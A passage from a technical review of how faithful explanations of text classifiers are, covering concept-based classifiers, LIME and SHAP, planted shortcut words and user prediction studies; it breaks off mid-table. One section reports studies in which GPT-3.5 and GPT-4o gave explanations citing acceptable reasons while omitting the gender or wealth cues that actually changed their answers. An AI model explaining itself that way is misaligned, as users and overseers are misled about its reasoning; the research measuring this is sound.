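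The concepts have no names at first. GPT-4o summarises each one in at most ten words, based on the ten texts in which it is most active. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, uses that summary to highlight new texts. The training procedure penalises differences between these highlights and the classifier's attention, which pushes the classifier towards concepts that a reader could recognise. This did not clearly reduce accuracy. On AG News, a collection of news articles sorted by topic, the classifier was 94.1% accurate, the same as an ordinary RoBERTa.

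In a test with 24 people, participants correctly predicted the classifier's output for 80.8% of beer reviews without explanations and 98.3% with them. For news articles, the figures were 70.8% and 86.7%. But the explanations stayed in view and showed how much each concept contributed to each label, so participants could read the answer off the screen. Participants did almost as well with explanations from a method that extracts concepts from a finished model, at 96.7% for beer reviews and 83.3% for news articles. The test therefore provides little evidence that building concepts into the classifier helps users more than extracting them afterward.

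Labadie-Tamayo, Slijepčević and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models*, start from concepts that people already have words for. Social scientists drew up a list of adjectives for hate speech and for replies that oppose it, such as "insulting", "sexist" and "conciliatory". For each adjective, the researchers ask a Llama model whether it describes the text, and take the probability that the answer begins with "yes". A small neural network then predicts the label from these scores alone:

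$$z = \mathrm{sigmoid}(Wv) \odot v$$

Here $v$ is the list of scores. The sigmoid produces a number between 0 and 1 for each adjective, and $\odot$ multiplies each score by the corresponding number. An adjective with a high value in $z$ counts as relevant. Across five collections of text, the classifier had an average F1 of 0.685, compared with 0.713 for the best conventional neural network.

Fifteen of the researchers' colleagues rated the five adjectives that the explanations gave as most relevant to each of eight replies to hate speech. They rated an adjective relevant 252 times, maybe relevant 180 times and irrelevant 168 times. For replies phrased as questions, 45% of the ratings were "irrelevant" and only 25% were "relevant". These ratings measure plausibility, and the researchers present the overall result as a success. The "irrelevant" ratings are arguably more encouraging, because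 they show that this classifier's explanations can contradict what people expect.

### How far the built-in concepts answer the objection

Both designs rule out the worst case, because explanations can include only concepts on the classifier's list, and the text can affect the label only through those concepts. (Another version of the hate-speech model is an exception. It also receives an ordinary neural encoding of the text, so it can bypass the adjectives.) But users can still form false beliefs in at least two ways.

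To test each adjective's importance, Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues shuffled its scores among the texts in two collections, leaving the other adjectives' scores intact. On average, the F1 score changed by less than 0.004. The one clear exception was "insulting", where shuffling lowered F1 by 0.037 on German posts from X. Many of the adjectives mean nearly the same thing, so when "degrading" is shuffled, "derogatory" and "pejorative" can make up for it. A user who learns that "degrading" was relevant to a prediction may therefore wrongly expect the label to change without it. However, these F1 scores cover whole collections, and individual predictions may have changed more.

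An adjective can also have high relevance without supporting the label. The values in $z$ go into another network with a hidden layer, where a large value can count for or against any label. Sun and colleagues' design is better in this respect because it gives each concept one weight for each label.

A concept's name can also give users false beliefs. In one exchange, the hate-speech model listed "sexist" and "gender discriminatory" as relevant to an abusive comment, but these words described the message the comment was answering. When the researchers added a definition of each adjective to the prompt, the new scores correlated with the old ones at only about 0.6. The classifier does use a score called "sexist", but Llama produced that score from a particular prompt, and it may not match what a user means by the word.

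The name of each of Sun and colleagues' concepts summarizes ten examples and may not cover everything that activates the concept. Only 60% to 85% of the concepts, depending on the task, had a clear meaning. RoBERTa's representation of a word also depends on its context, so a concept may be active on "aroma" because of another word in the sentence.

Checking whether a classifier uses the concept an explanation names requires changing that concept in the text. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for concept-based explanations, does this with a causal model of how the concepts in a text depend on one another. It gives one concept a new value, works out what else should change as a result, generates the new text and records the effect on the classifier's output. A faithful explanation of one prediction should match the effect in that text, and a faithful summary of the classifier should match the average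 effect over many texts.

### Language models that explain their own answers

A language model that both labels a text and explains the label, as ChatGPT did with the product reviews, is not limited to a fixed list of concepts, and its explanation may name concepts that did not affect the label. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) measured whether the concepts that such models name change their answers. In one example, they asked GPT-3.5 which of two people was better qualified to be a nurse. It chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped only the genders, it chose the other candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations mentioned age, skills and character, but never gender.

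To turn this into a score, the researchers had GPT-4o list the concepts in a question and rewrite the question with one concept changed or removed. The effect of a concept $C$ in question $x$ is

$$\mathrm{CE}(x,C)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(Y\mid x_i)\,\|\,P(Y\mid x)\big)$$

where $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are the rewritten questions and $P(Y\mid x)$ is how often the model gives each answer. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is 0 if the answers are unchanged and grows as they shift. The researchers compare this effect with the share of explanations that cite the concept as an influence. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two across the concepts in a question.

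One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale, one of whom asks for help with measurements, and asks who is generally incompetent. These are the results for GPT-4o:

| Concept | Effect on the answer | Share of explanations citing it |
|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| The event they signed up for | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Their wealth | 0.64 | 0.00 |

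The plain correlation for these three rows is −0.5. Matton and colleagues report −0.34 because their statistical method also draws on the other questions. GPT-4o nearly always answered "undetermined", and its explanations called the question ambiguous. When the information about wealth was removed, it often named the man who had asked for help, so the ambiguity does not fully explain its original answers.

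The scores over 30 questions of each type were:

| Questions | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social bias | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Medical exam | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

With so few questions, the scores are imprecise. The 90% interval for GPT-4o on social bias runs from 0.24 to 0.86, so the ranking of the models is uncertain. The pattern in the social bias explanations is more informative than the scores. Both GPT models regularly cited what people did, whether or not it mattered, and regularly left out who they were. They gave reasons that a reader would find acceptable, which is what critics of concept-based explanations fear. However, the social bias questions came from a test designed to provoke misleading explanations, all three models date from 2024 or earlier, and choosing among set answers is similar to text classification but not the same task.

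*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests of whether explanations are faithful do not suit language models, partly because asking a model for an explanation can itself make its answers worse. That effect is less of a problem for Matton and colleagues, who collected an explanation with every answer, before and after each change.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a different standard: an explanation is faithful if it helps an observer predict the model's answers to related questions. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), explanations helped people predict answers to altered questions, but how much depended on the type of alteration. These results are compatible with Matton and colleagues' findings. An explanation that cites a nurse's skills and omits gender could help people predict the answer when the skills change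 but mislead them when the genders are swapped.

Recent work tries to make the explanations more accurate. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025), the closest to ordinary text classification, reports training a model to name a word that influenced its label for a short text, such as "hate" in a complaint about early mornings. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a reward for mentioning added information if and only if it changes the decision.

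In *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, Luo and Abulnaga (2026) remove from the text every concept that the model's explanation did not credit, then ask the question again without changing the model. This made explanations more faithful on two datasets, because the model could no longer rely on concepts its explanation had left out. However, the second answer may differ from the first, so the improved explanation applies to the answer on the shortened text and not necessarily to the original decision.

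## Whether LIME and SHAP are a sound measure of what the classifier uses

Bastings and colleagues applied four attribution methods to one BERT model and one sentence from a film review containing the word "eastwood". Plain gradients gave the word the highest score in the sentence, integrated gradients a middling one, and LIME the lowest. If a user says that this classifier reacts to the name, a researcher will mark the answer right using the top words from plain gradients but wrong using those from LIME.

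The same doubt applies to the low scores Prasad and colleagues found, because either the people or integrated gradients could have been wrong about the models. Researchers therefore have to establish how accurate the attributions are before they can say how accurate the users are.

### Where the errors come from

LIME and most versions of SHAP remove words, which can leave a text unlike anything in the classifier's training data. In *LIME-LLM*, Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) show how "The movie was bad" can become "movie bad". The problem is worst for a classifier that judges grammar, because deleting words at random makes almost every altered text ungrammatical.

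LIME's accuracy also depends on the placeholder that replaces deleted words. In one of Bastings and colleagues' tests, two words together determined the label. Those words made up 88% of LIME's top two when the placeholder was a symbol for "unknown word", but only 62% when it was BERT's own blank symbol. The researchers suspect this is because the blank symbol doesn't appear when BERT is trained on the classification task.

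LIME and SHAP can split credit between related words. Suppose a classifier starts from a 0.4 probability of "fake", adds 0.3 if a review mentions "husband", "wife" or both, and adds 0.2 for "luxury". In a review with all three words, deleting only "husband" changes nothing, because "wife" is still there. SHAP splits the 0.3 evenly, giving "husband" and "wife" 0.15 each. A user who says the classifier relies mainly on mentions of a spouse is right, but LIME and SHAP would both rank "luxury" above "husband" and "wife".

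Some versions of SHAP can also credit a word that the classifier ignores. They estimate the output for a partial text by filling the gaps with words that usually accompany the remaining ones. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, cite earlier work showing that these versions can give large attributions to irrelevant features. For example, suppose "husband" adds 0.8 to a classifier's score and "my" adds nothing, but the two always occur together, in half of all reviews. The expected score is 0.4 before either word is known and 0.8 once one of them is. For a review that contains both, these versions of SHAP split the increase equally, giving each word 0.2.

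LIME's results also vary by chance. Knab and colleagues list instability among its main known faults, because the explanation can change with a minor edit to the text, a different sample of deletions or simply a second run. Testing more copies of the text with words deleted helps, up to a point. Bastings and colleagues planted a single word that determined the label in a collection of toxic comments, and LIME ranked it first in 67% of texts with 100 copies per text and in all of them with 3,000. When the label depended on the order of two words, the same increase raised LIME's precision from 51% to 78%, mostly within the first 1,000 copies. Averages over many texts are much steadier than single explanations. Mihaila and colleagues ran LIME with 30 random seeds, and the 95% confidence intervals for its average scores were no wider than ±0.003.

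The last cause of error would remain even with unlimited copies and perfect grammar. LIME and SHAP give each word one number to be added to the others, so they cannot express an interaction like the one in "not great". Here are invented probabilities of "positive" for a similar phrase, "not good", with the best additive fit when all four copies count equally:

| Words kept | Classifier | Additive fit |
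|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| good | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| not | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| not good | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The fit gives "good" a coefficient of 0 and "not" one of −0.4, the same as their SHAP values, and it misses every value in the table by 0.2. Yet adding "good" always changes the probability by 0.4, up or down, while "not" has no effect on its own. If LIME ignored the copy with neither word because it is furthest from the original, "good" would get −0.4 instead of 0. A user who says that "good" matters is right about this classifier, and one who says that "not" is negative in itself is wrong, but the attributions suggest that the first user is wrong and the second is right.

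### What the impossibility results rule out

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that some of these failures are unavoidable for any method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for an input and its average output over a set of baseline inputs. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate effects of its features, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's own effect. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

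The reason is easiest to see with a single numerical feature. Completeness then fixes the attribution:

$$\phi = f(x) - E[f(X)]$$

The attribution here is the output at $x$ minus the average output, so if both are 0.7, it is 0, even if the output rises steeply around $x$. If the model then changes only far from $x$, so that the average falls to 0.2, the attribution becomes 0.5. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any behaviour near the input and any attribution, a flexible class of models, such as neural networks, contains a model with both.

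Suppose someone uses only the attribution to decide whether a model responds to small changes in a feature. Let $a$ be the chance of a correct "yes" for the responsive model on which their rule does worst, and $b$ the chance of a correct "no" for the unresponsive model on which it does worst. The theorem states that

$$a + b \le 1$$

A coin toss already achieves 0.5 and 0.5.

That is a worst case, and a real classifier might be easier. But even for a family of very simple curves with one random coefficient, the researchers found that the sign of the attribution gave the wrong direction of the effect more than a quarter of the time. They then trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in nearly all the tests. LIME and plain gradients did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well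 on images.

The theorem does not show that any particular attribution is wrong. It does not apply to linear models, where the usual methods recover the model's behaviour, or to LIME, which is not complete and linear in the required sense. The proof also assumes that features have a continuous range, or at least more than a few possible values, whereas a word is either present or absent. None of the experiments used text. Even so, SHAP can fail on features with only two values. In the table above, "good" gets a SHAP value of 0 even though it changes the output every time.

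The theorem also doesn't prevent anyone from finding out what a model does by running it. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to detect a response to any of ten numerical features with over 90% reliability and no false alarms, provided that the output does not change too abruptly. Testing words takes fewer runs. For a 20-word review, deleting each word in turn takes 20 runs, and deleting each pair takes another 190.

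### Classifiers whose features are known

Researchers can check a user's belief about a bag-of-words logistic regression without LIME. If a user says that "my" counts towards "fake", the researcher can look up the word's weight. Qu and colleagues' study of words like "problems" used this approach, and Kulesza and colleagues' mail sorter could be inspected in a similar way, so neither study's results depend on an attribution method.

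A neural network has no list of the features it uses, but researchers can train one so that they know some of them. Bastings and colleagues copied some training texts, inserted made-up words that determined the label, and added the copies to the training data, making it 20% larger. BERT models trained on this data were at least 99.7% accurate on new texts that all contained the made-up words. Models trained on the original data were right half the time, as with guessing, so the BERT models trained on the larger set must have been using the made-up words.

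There were three kinds of shortcut: a single word, a word that counts only if another is present, and a pair whose order determines the label. The table shows what share of each method's top-ranked words were the planted ones, as a range over three collections of text, with BERT and one of the better settings for each method:

| Method | Single word | Word in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
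| LIME | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.71–0.78 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.69–0.99 | 0.50–0.62 | 0.47–0.71 |
| Plain gradients | 0.99 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 |

LIME is nearly perfect at the simplest task but noticeably worse when the rule depends on two words together. A score of 0.5 in the last two columns can mean that a method always finds one word of the pair and misses the other, so a user would learn only half of the rule. Plain gradients seem to do better, but on an older type of network they ranked the single planted word first in only 29% to 37% of the toxic comments. The study did not include SHAP.

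These shortcuts are artificially strong, because the words are made up and the complete shortcut always gives the right label. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, instead used actors' names and trained GPT-2, an early language model, to classify short extracts from film reviews. About 0.3% of the training extracts contained an actor's name that always appeared with the same label. Swapping such a name into a review with the opposite label lowered accuracy by 33 percentage points on average. When the shortcut appeared in only 0.1% of extracts and matched the label 80% of the time, accuracy still fell by 4 points.

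Swapping one actor's name for another leaves the sentence intact, so the swap cleanly measures how much the classifier relies on the actor. LIME distinguished the planted names from random names better than integrated gradients did. This supports using LIME to look for single conspicuous cues, but it doesn't show how well LIME ranks the many weaker words in an ordinary review.

### Filling the gaps with a language model

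Mihaila and colleagues proposed LIME-LLM in January 2026 to repair LIME. Like LIME, it makes copies of a text with some words removed, but it has Claude Sonnet 4.5 fill the gaps and leave the other words unchanged. An earlier method had a language model paraphrase the whole text, which changes so many words at once that their effects are hard to separate. Each LIME-LLM explanation uses 20 copies, half meant to preserve the classifier's label and half meant to reverse it. LIME-LLM then fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs, as LIME does.

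The test set had 150 texts, 50 for each of three tasks, all of which a BERT classifier had labelled correctly. People had marked the words that justified the label. The scores below are the chance that a method ranks a marked word above an unmarked one, so 0.5 is what random ranking would achieve:

| Method | Sentiment | Hate speech | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
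| Integrated gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

Mihaila and colleagues call these scores fidelity, but they measure plausibility, because they compare the explanations with what people marked, not with what BERT used. LIME-LLM may also have an unfair advantage. Its language model is given the label to aim for, and the procedure favours removing words that look important, such as strong sentiment words, so human expectations can enter the explanation before the classifier produces any output. When the researchers replaced Claude with GPT-4.1, the sentiment score fell from 0.681 to 0.578, although the classifier was the same.

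LIME's low scores are also puzzling. If broken text only added noise, LIME would score about 0.5, but it scored 0.255, which means it consistently ranked the marked words low. The grammar classifier might rely little on those words, or LIME might be at fault, and comparison with human markings is not enough to tell which.

### Agreement with a sentiment dictionary

Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2026), in *A Human-Centered Validation of the Explainability-Performance Coefficient*, come close to the same mistake, in a paper from July. Their coefficient is itself a test of faithfulness. It blanks out the $k$% of words that an explanation ranks lowest, then separately blanks out the rest, and compares the classifier's accuracy in the two cases:

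$$\mathrm{EPC}(k) = \frac{k}{100}\cdot\frac{A_{\text{low blanked}} - A_{\text{high blanked}}}{A}$$

$A$ is the accuracy on full texts. If $A$ is 0.90, and accuracy falls to 0.88 without the lowest-ranked 80% of words but to 0.55 without the top 20%, the coefficient is 0.29. On film reviews, integrated gradients scored 0.92 when the results were summarized over all values of $k$, higher than three simpler methods, which scored about 0.80.

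To validate this ranking, the researchers used AFINN, a dictionary in which people scored English words for sentiment from −5 to +5. They counted how often each word was among the five highest or five lowest attributions in a review, and correlated the counts with the dictionary's scores. The correlation was 0.65 for integrated gradients and 0.58 to 0.61 for the other methods. This ranked the methods in the same order as the coefficient had, which the researchers take as support for using the coefficient to measure fidelity. But two of the four methods are mathematically the same here, so there are only three distinct results to rank.

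The AFINN dictionary cannot show what the classifier used. According to integrated gradients, the most consistently positive word was "7", which was among the top five every time it occurred. The "7" presumably comes from ratings such as "7/10", and Bastings and colleagues cite findings that BERT models trained on the same reviews largely ignore the rest of the text when it contains a rating. Because AFINN scores "7" as 0, comparing explanations with the dictionary does not reward a method for finding this shortcut. Oliva and Lago-Fernández also left out words that occurred fewer than 20 times, because a network may treat a rare name like "Gollum" as a sign of praise. Faithful and plausible explanations are most likely to differ on these rare words.

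In their own image tests, one method highlighted only blue sky in a photograph of a parachutist, entirely outside the area that people had marked. The classifier was still 96% confident of the right label from those pixels alone.

Human markings are not a stable standard, because they change with the instructions. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, had crowd workers mark the important words in 100 film-review sentences under seven sets of instructions. The average share of words marked ranged from 21% to 45%. The model and its attributions stayed the same, but the instructions changed which attribution method agreed better with people. Integrated gradients scored higher than plain gradients (0.47 versus 0.42) when workers marked words whose removal would make them less sure of the sentiment, and lower (0.34 versus 0.41) when workers saw examples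 with whole phrases marked.

### Editing out one cue at a time

Ravuru and Srivastava's UNMASK, from August 2026, tests the classifier directly. Each candidate cue is a small piece of code that checks a text for one feature, such as "never" in the second sentence, and returns true or false, so it is clear which texts have the cue. UNMASK keeps cues that correlate with the same label in two separate parts of the data. For example, "never" correlates with the label "contradiction" in natural language inference, but this does not prove that the model relies on the word.

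A first check looks for signs of reliance without editing anything. Sentence pairs with "never" really are contradictions more often than others, so even a perfect model would give that label more often when the word is present. UNMASK therefore looks only at pairs that contain "never" but have a different true label, and compares how often the model wrongly answers "contradiction" with how often it gives that answer when "never" is absent:

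$$r_{\text{present}} = P(\hat{y} = y_k \mid \text{cue present},\ y \ne y_k) \quad\text{against}\quad r_{\text{absent}}$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the model's answer, $y$ is the true label and $y_k$ is the label that goes with the cue. If the model wrongly answered "contradiction" for 12% of such pairs and for 5% of comparable pairs without "never", we would suspect that it uses the cue. But pairs with "never" might be harder for some other reason, so a cue that passes this check still has to go through the next test.

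In that test, GPT-4o rewrites texts to remove the cue while keeping the true label. Code confirms that the cue is gone, and a second language model checks the meaning. A human audit of 100 accepted rewrites found the label intact in 94. UNMASK then measures the change in the probability of the suspected label, and counts the cue as used if the average fall is statistically significant and larger than a set minimum, which was 3 percentage points in the inference tests. BERT used nine of the ten cues and RoBERTa used six, and each of these passed the threshold in all three training runs. Neither model used the cue that combined "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second. This cue multiplied the odds of "contradiction" by ten in the data, so a user who had studied the training texts carefully would have had good reason to think, wrongly, that both models used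 it.

Ravuru and Srivastava note that rewriting a text to remove a cue cannot hold everything else in the text constant. When a text contains several cues, GPT-4o removes them together by default, so the measured fall may overstate each cue's effect.

For sentiment, they tested 13 words strongly associated with a label in two collections of film reviews, and found that BERT relied on none of them. The average change in probability was under 0.01. The test shows that BERT did not need those particular words, not that it ignores praise. A rewrite that removes "wonderful" from a positive review has to keep the review positive, so other praise either remains or takes its place.

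### Grading a user's answer

To grade a stated feature, the researcher must therefore first decide what the user meant. "It relies on 'wonderful'" could be a claim about the word or about praise in general. The researcher should test the first claim by replacing "wonderful" with other praise, and the second by replacing all the praise with neutral description. The first claim could easily be false and the second true of the same classifier.

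Suppose a user claims that a BERT classifier treats "luxury" as a sign of a fake hotel review. To test this, the researcher needs reviews that contain the word, several natural replacements for it, and the classifier's output before and after each change. Control edits to other words in the same reviews would show how much the output moves after any small change. If replacing "luxury" lowers the probability of "fake" by clearly more than the control edits do, and by more than a margin set in advance, the user is right about the word and its direction. For a claim about two words, such as "'good' counts against a review after 'not'", the researcher needs versions with both words, each word alone, and neither. LIME and SHAP are still useful for suggesting words to test, including words that no user named.

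Marking a user's answer wrong takes more evidence. If removing "luxury" doesn't change the output, another word in the review may be having the same effect, as "wife" did for "husband". The researcher should also remove related words together and add "luxury" to reviews that lack it. There is good reason to say the user was mistaken only if the output stays much the same in all these tests.

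## Whether explanations help users predict the classifier

Properly checking one feature that a user names can take dozens of edits, so most researchers use forward simulation, in which people predict the classifier's output on new texts. Hase and Bansal (2020) argue in *Evaluating Explainable AI* that someone who can do this probably understands why the model gives its outputs. Predictions are also easier to mark than free-text answers.

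The inference can fail in both directions. Users with true beliefs about single words can still predict wrongly if they don't know how the words combine. Users can also predict well while knowing nothing about the classifier, simply by labelling the text correctly. Suppose that a classifier with two labels is right with probability $a$, that a person is right with probability $h$, and that their mistakes are unrelated. They then agree with probability

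$$ah + (1-a)(1-h)$$

If $a$ is 0.9 and $h$ is 0.95, this is 0.86. The person could believe that the classifier counts commas and still predict 86% of its outputs. If the researcher picks test texts so that the classifier gets half of them wrong, $a$ is 0.5 and the person's score falls to 50%, however good they are at the task.

### Highlights on the text to be predicted

Nguyen (2018) ran an early version of the test, described in *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*. Two small neural networks sorted film reviews into positive and negative and newsgroup posts into atheism and Christianity. Crowd workers saw a text with 10 or 20 highlighted words and guessed the network's output. The words came from LIME, from deleting each word in turn, from plain gradients, or from a random draw. These are the shares of correct guesses:

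| Source of the highlights | Film reviews | Newsgroup posts |
|---|---|---|
| Random words | 52% | 62% |
| LIME, 500 altered copies | 80% | 74% |
| LIME, 5,000 altered copies | 85% | 76% |
| Deletion | 87% | 74% |
| Plain gradients | 85% | 79% |

The gains are large, but no group saw the texts without highlights, and random highlights may be worse than none. With ten random words highlighted, workers guessed "positive" for about 65% of the positive reviews and 54% of the negative ones. Careful readers would have separated the two much better. Most workers were apparently judging by the highlighted words, so they would probably have done better than 52% with plain text.

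Judging by the highlights makes sense, because they can reveal the classifier's output. An explanation of the output "positive" marks the words that support "positive". In one of Nguyen's examples, the network wrongly called a negative review positive, and the highlighted words included "funniest" and "hilarious". A reader can infer the network's answer from those words without any belief about how it treats other reviews. The LIME explanations that Hase and Bansal used list the weights, their sum and the predicted output, so showing one for a test text would reveal the answer directly. González and colleagues' reading-comprehension experiment had a similar weakness.

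Highlights failed when the words did not suggest the label they supported. The network classified another negative review as positive partly because "quentin" and "clint" were associated with positive reviews in its training data. Most workers guessed wrong even though the highlights included both names. They also guessed wrong about a post from the atheism group that the network had assigned to Christianity because of words such as "thank", "mail" and "question". Users had the most to learn about the network in these cases, but the highlights did not show which label the words supported.

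Böck, Slijepčević and Zeppelzauer (2024) also left the explanations in view in *Exploring the Plausibility of Hate and Counter Speech Detectors with Explainable AI*. Their BERT classifier distinguished counter speech (comments that oppose hate) from other YouTube comments. Participants guessed its label for five comments, first from the text alone and then with the words coloured by LIME, integrated gradients or a method based on BERT's attention. Accuracy was at least 12.9% higher with the colours. But participants saw the same five comments both times, always without colours first, and the classifier labelled all five correctly, although its accuracy on the full test set was only 73%. Participants could therefore have improved without forming any belief about BERT, by reading the colours, reconsidering the comments or working out the correct labels.

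### Four controls

Hase and Bansal designed their experiment to rule out most of these shortcuts. It had four controls:

- The test texts were not the ones that came with explanations.
- Participants first made predictions without explanations, which gave a baseline.
- The model was right on half of the test texts and wrong on the other half.
- Participants had to answer for every text, so a method could not do well by helping with only a few.

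The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. In the text task, a recurrent neural network classified sentences from film reviews with 81% accuracy. Participants studied 16 examples with the network's outputs and predicted its output for 16 or 32 new sentences. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the network's output for the same new sentences again.

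In a second test, called counterfactual simulation, participants saw a sentence and the network's output for it, then predicted the output for an altered version. In the second round they also saw an explanation of the original output. It stayed on the screen while they made their predictions, but it did not cover the altered sentence.

Before seeing explanations, participants predicted about 63% of the network's outputs on text. The table shows how much this changed, in percentage points, with both tests combined:

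| Explanation | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | −8.6 to +10.6 |
| Words that nearly guarantee the output (Anchor) | +1.7 | −7.7 to +11.1 |
| A similar training example | +3.7 | −6.0 to +13.4 |
| A series of edits that reverses the output | −1.9 | −15.2 to +11.3 |
| All four together | +3.8 | −7.3 to +14.9 |

None of these changes is statistically significant. The intervals are wide enough to include a gain of ten points from LIME or a loss of eight, so the experiment does not establish whether explanations help with text. The estimates may also be slightly too high. Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations, but participants had also seen the examples and the test sentences a second time, which alone could have helped.

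LIME did help with a second task, in which a network used facts about a person to predict whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. Users' accuracy at predicting the network's output rose by 11.3 points (p = 0.014). One likely reason is that every record lists the same kinds of facts, so users can apply what they learn from one record to others, whereas most of the words in one film review don't occur in the next.

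One of the altered sentences shows how LIME could help users predict the output. The network classified the original, "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", as positive. LIME gave "funny" and "moment" positive weights and "sucks" a negative one. The altered version replaced "sucks" with "bothers" and kept "funny moment", so the explanation suggested, correctly, that the output would stay the same. Among participants who saw LIME or a similar training example, five of six predicted this correctly, compared with three of six beforehand.

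The other original, "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events", was also classified as positive. Replacing "bittersweet", "rich" and "human" with "teary", "vibrant" and "devoid" turned the output negative. Across all the methods, only 7 of 13 answers were right. LIME's explanation was at least partly at fault, because it had given all three original words weights below 0.04, and a careful reader who trusted it would have expected no change.

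### A task with unfamiliar cues

Most people know which words make a film review positive, but far fewer know which words make a text look machine-written, so they have more to learn from explanations of how a detector classifies such text. Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024) adapted Hase and Bansal's design to these detectors in *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*. Their 36 participants were computer science students, from bachelor's to doctoral level, and 27 had never worked with explanation methods. Each student saw one of three detectors and one explanation method. The researchers chose test documents whose explanations resembled those of the training documents, which should have made it easier for the students to apply what they had learned.

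| Method | Correct before | Correct after | p | "Will help me predict" (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 75.5% | 77.8% | 0.551 | 2.84 |
| Anchor | 69.4% | 69.9% | 1.000 | 2.51 |
| LIME | 74.1% | 64.4% | 0.006 | 3.31 |

SHAP helped most, but its small gain could easily be chance. After students saw LIME explanations, their accuracy at predicting the detectors fell by 9.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 13.12%. With 12 students per method and 18 test documents each, that means correct answers fell from 160 out of 216 to 139. The significance test treats the 216 answers as independent although they came from 12 people, so the p-value is probably too low. Still, accuracy fell for all three detectors, by 7 to 11 points.

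LIME may have taught the students false beliefs because its explanations were wrong. Schoenegger and colleagues checked this with documents that mixed human and ChatGPT sentences. If a detector calls such a document machine-written, the most important word should usually come from one of ChatGPT's sentences. LIME's top word came from the right kind of sentence in 55% of documents, about as often as with random scores (57%), compared with 69% for SHAP. LIME's explanations of the same document also varied a lot from run to run. But deleting LIME's top few words lowered the detectors' accuracy slightly faster than deleting SHAP's. The researchers suspect that the length of the explanations mattered too, because LIME showed ten words and SHAP scored every word, but they did not test this.

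The researchers also did not balance the test documents by whether the detector's output was correct, as Hase and Bansal did, but only by the output itself. Two of the detectors were right 99% and 92% of the time, so a student who could recognise ChatGPT's style would have predicted those two well from the start. LIME may have led such students to doubt their own good judgement of whether ChatGPT wrote a text. If so, the drop is weaker evidence of what they believed about the detector.

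### Ratings of usefulness

The students who saw LIME tended to agree that it would help them predict the detector, but then did worse. LIME also got the highest ratings for showing why the detector had made a decision (3.60 out of 5, against 3.06 for SHAP) and how the detector worked. Different students rated each method, so part of the difference in ratings could come from differences between the groups.

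Böck and colleagues found a similar mismatch when the same people rated every method. LIME had the best average rating on all five questions, which covered qualities such as trustworthiness and helpfulness. But participants had predicted slightly better with integrated gradients. Their confidence had been lowest with integrated gradients (2.7 out of 5) and highest with no explanation (3.6). The ratings came from a separate set of comments with a different display, so they are not strictly comparable with the prediction results.

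Hase and Bansal tested whether participants answered correctly more often on sentences whose explanations they rated highly. Participants rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on how well it showed why the system "thought what it did". For text, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. Ratings and accuracy may be modestly linked, but researchers who collect only ratings can't assume that the explanation people like best teaches them the most. Rahimi and Jain found that people also accept random highlights about half the time, so a short list of plausible words may get good ratings whether or not it is accurate.

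### Features named alongside predictions

The most direct way to test whether predictions reflect beliefs is to record both. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) did so in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, though with images. The 64 participants, all with a technical background, predicted whether a network would recognise a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, they saw 12 similar ones with the network's results and named two or three features they thought the network was sensitive to. Half also saw heat maps on the 12 examples, but never on the photograph whose result they had to predict.

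With heat maps, 84% of the features people named were things a map can mark, such as ears, legs or an outline, compared with 55% without maps. The other features named were general properties such as background, colour or image quality. The maps improved predictions much less, from 55.1% to 60.7% correct (p = 0.045).

The researchers did not check the named features against the network, for example by hiding a horse's legs and running the network again, so it is unclear whether the change was an improvement. Heat maps can't mark brightness or contrast, and Alqaraawi and colleagues note that the maps may draw attention away from such properties even when the network depends on them. Participants also overestimated the network's accuracy, predicting that it would be right 67% of the time when it was right on 43% of the photographs.

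In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made up the classification rule themselves, so they could also score the features participants named. They recruited 200 degree holders online, about two-thirds of them without a technical background. A simulated AI sorted line graphs into two classes according to whether one short stretch contained a peak or a valley. The rest of each line was random and had its own peaks and valleys, so participants could not work out the answer from common sense. A highlight marked the important stretch and stayed visible during the test, but participants still had to know what to look for within it.

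For three of the four groups, the researchers shifted the highlight so that it only partly covered the right stretch:

| Overlap with the right stretch | Correct predictions | Named the right feature |
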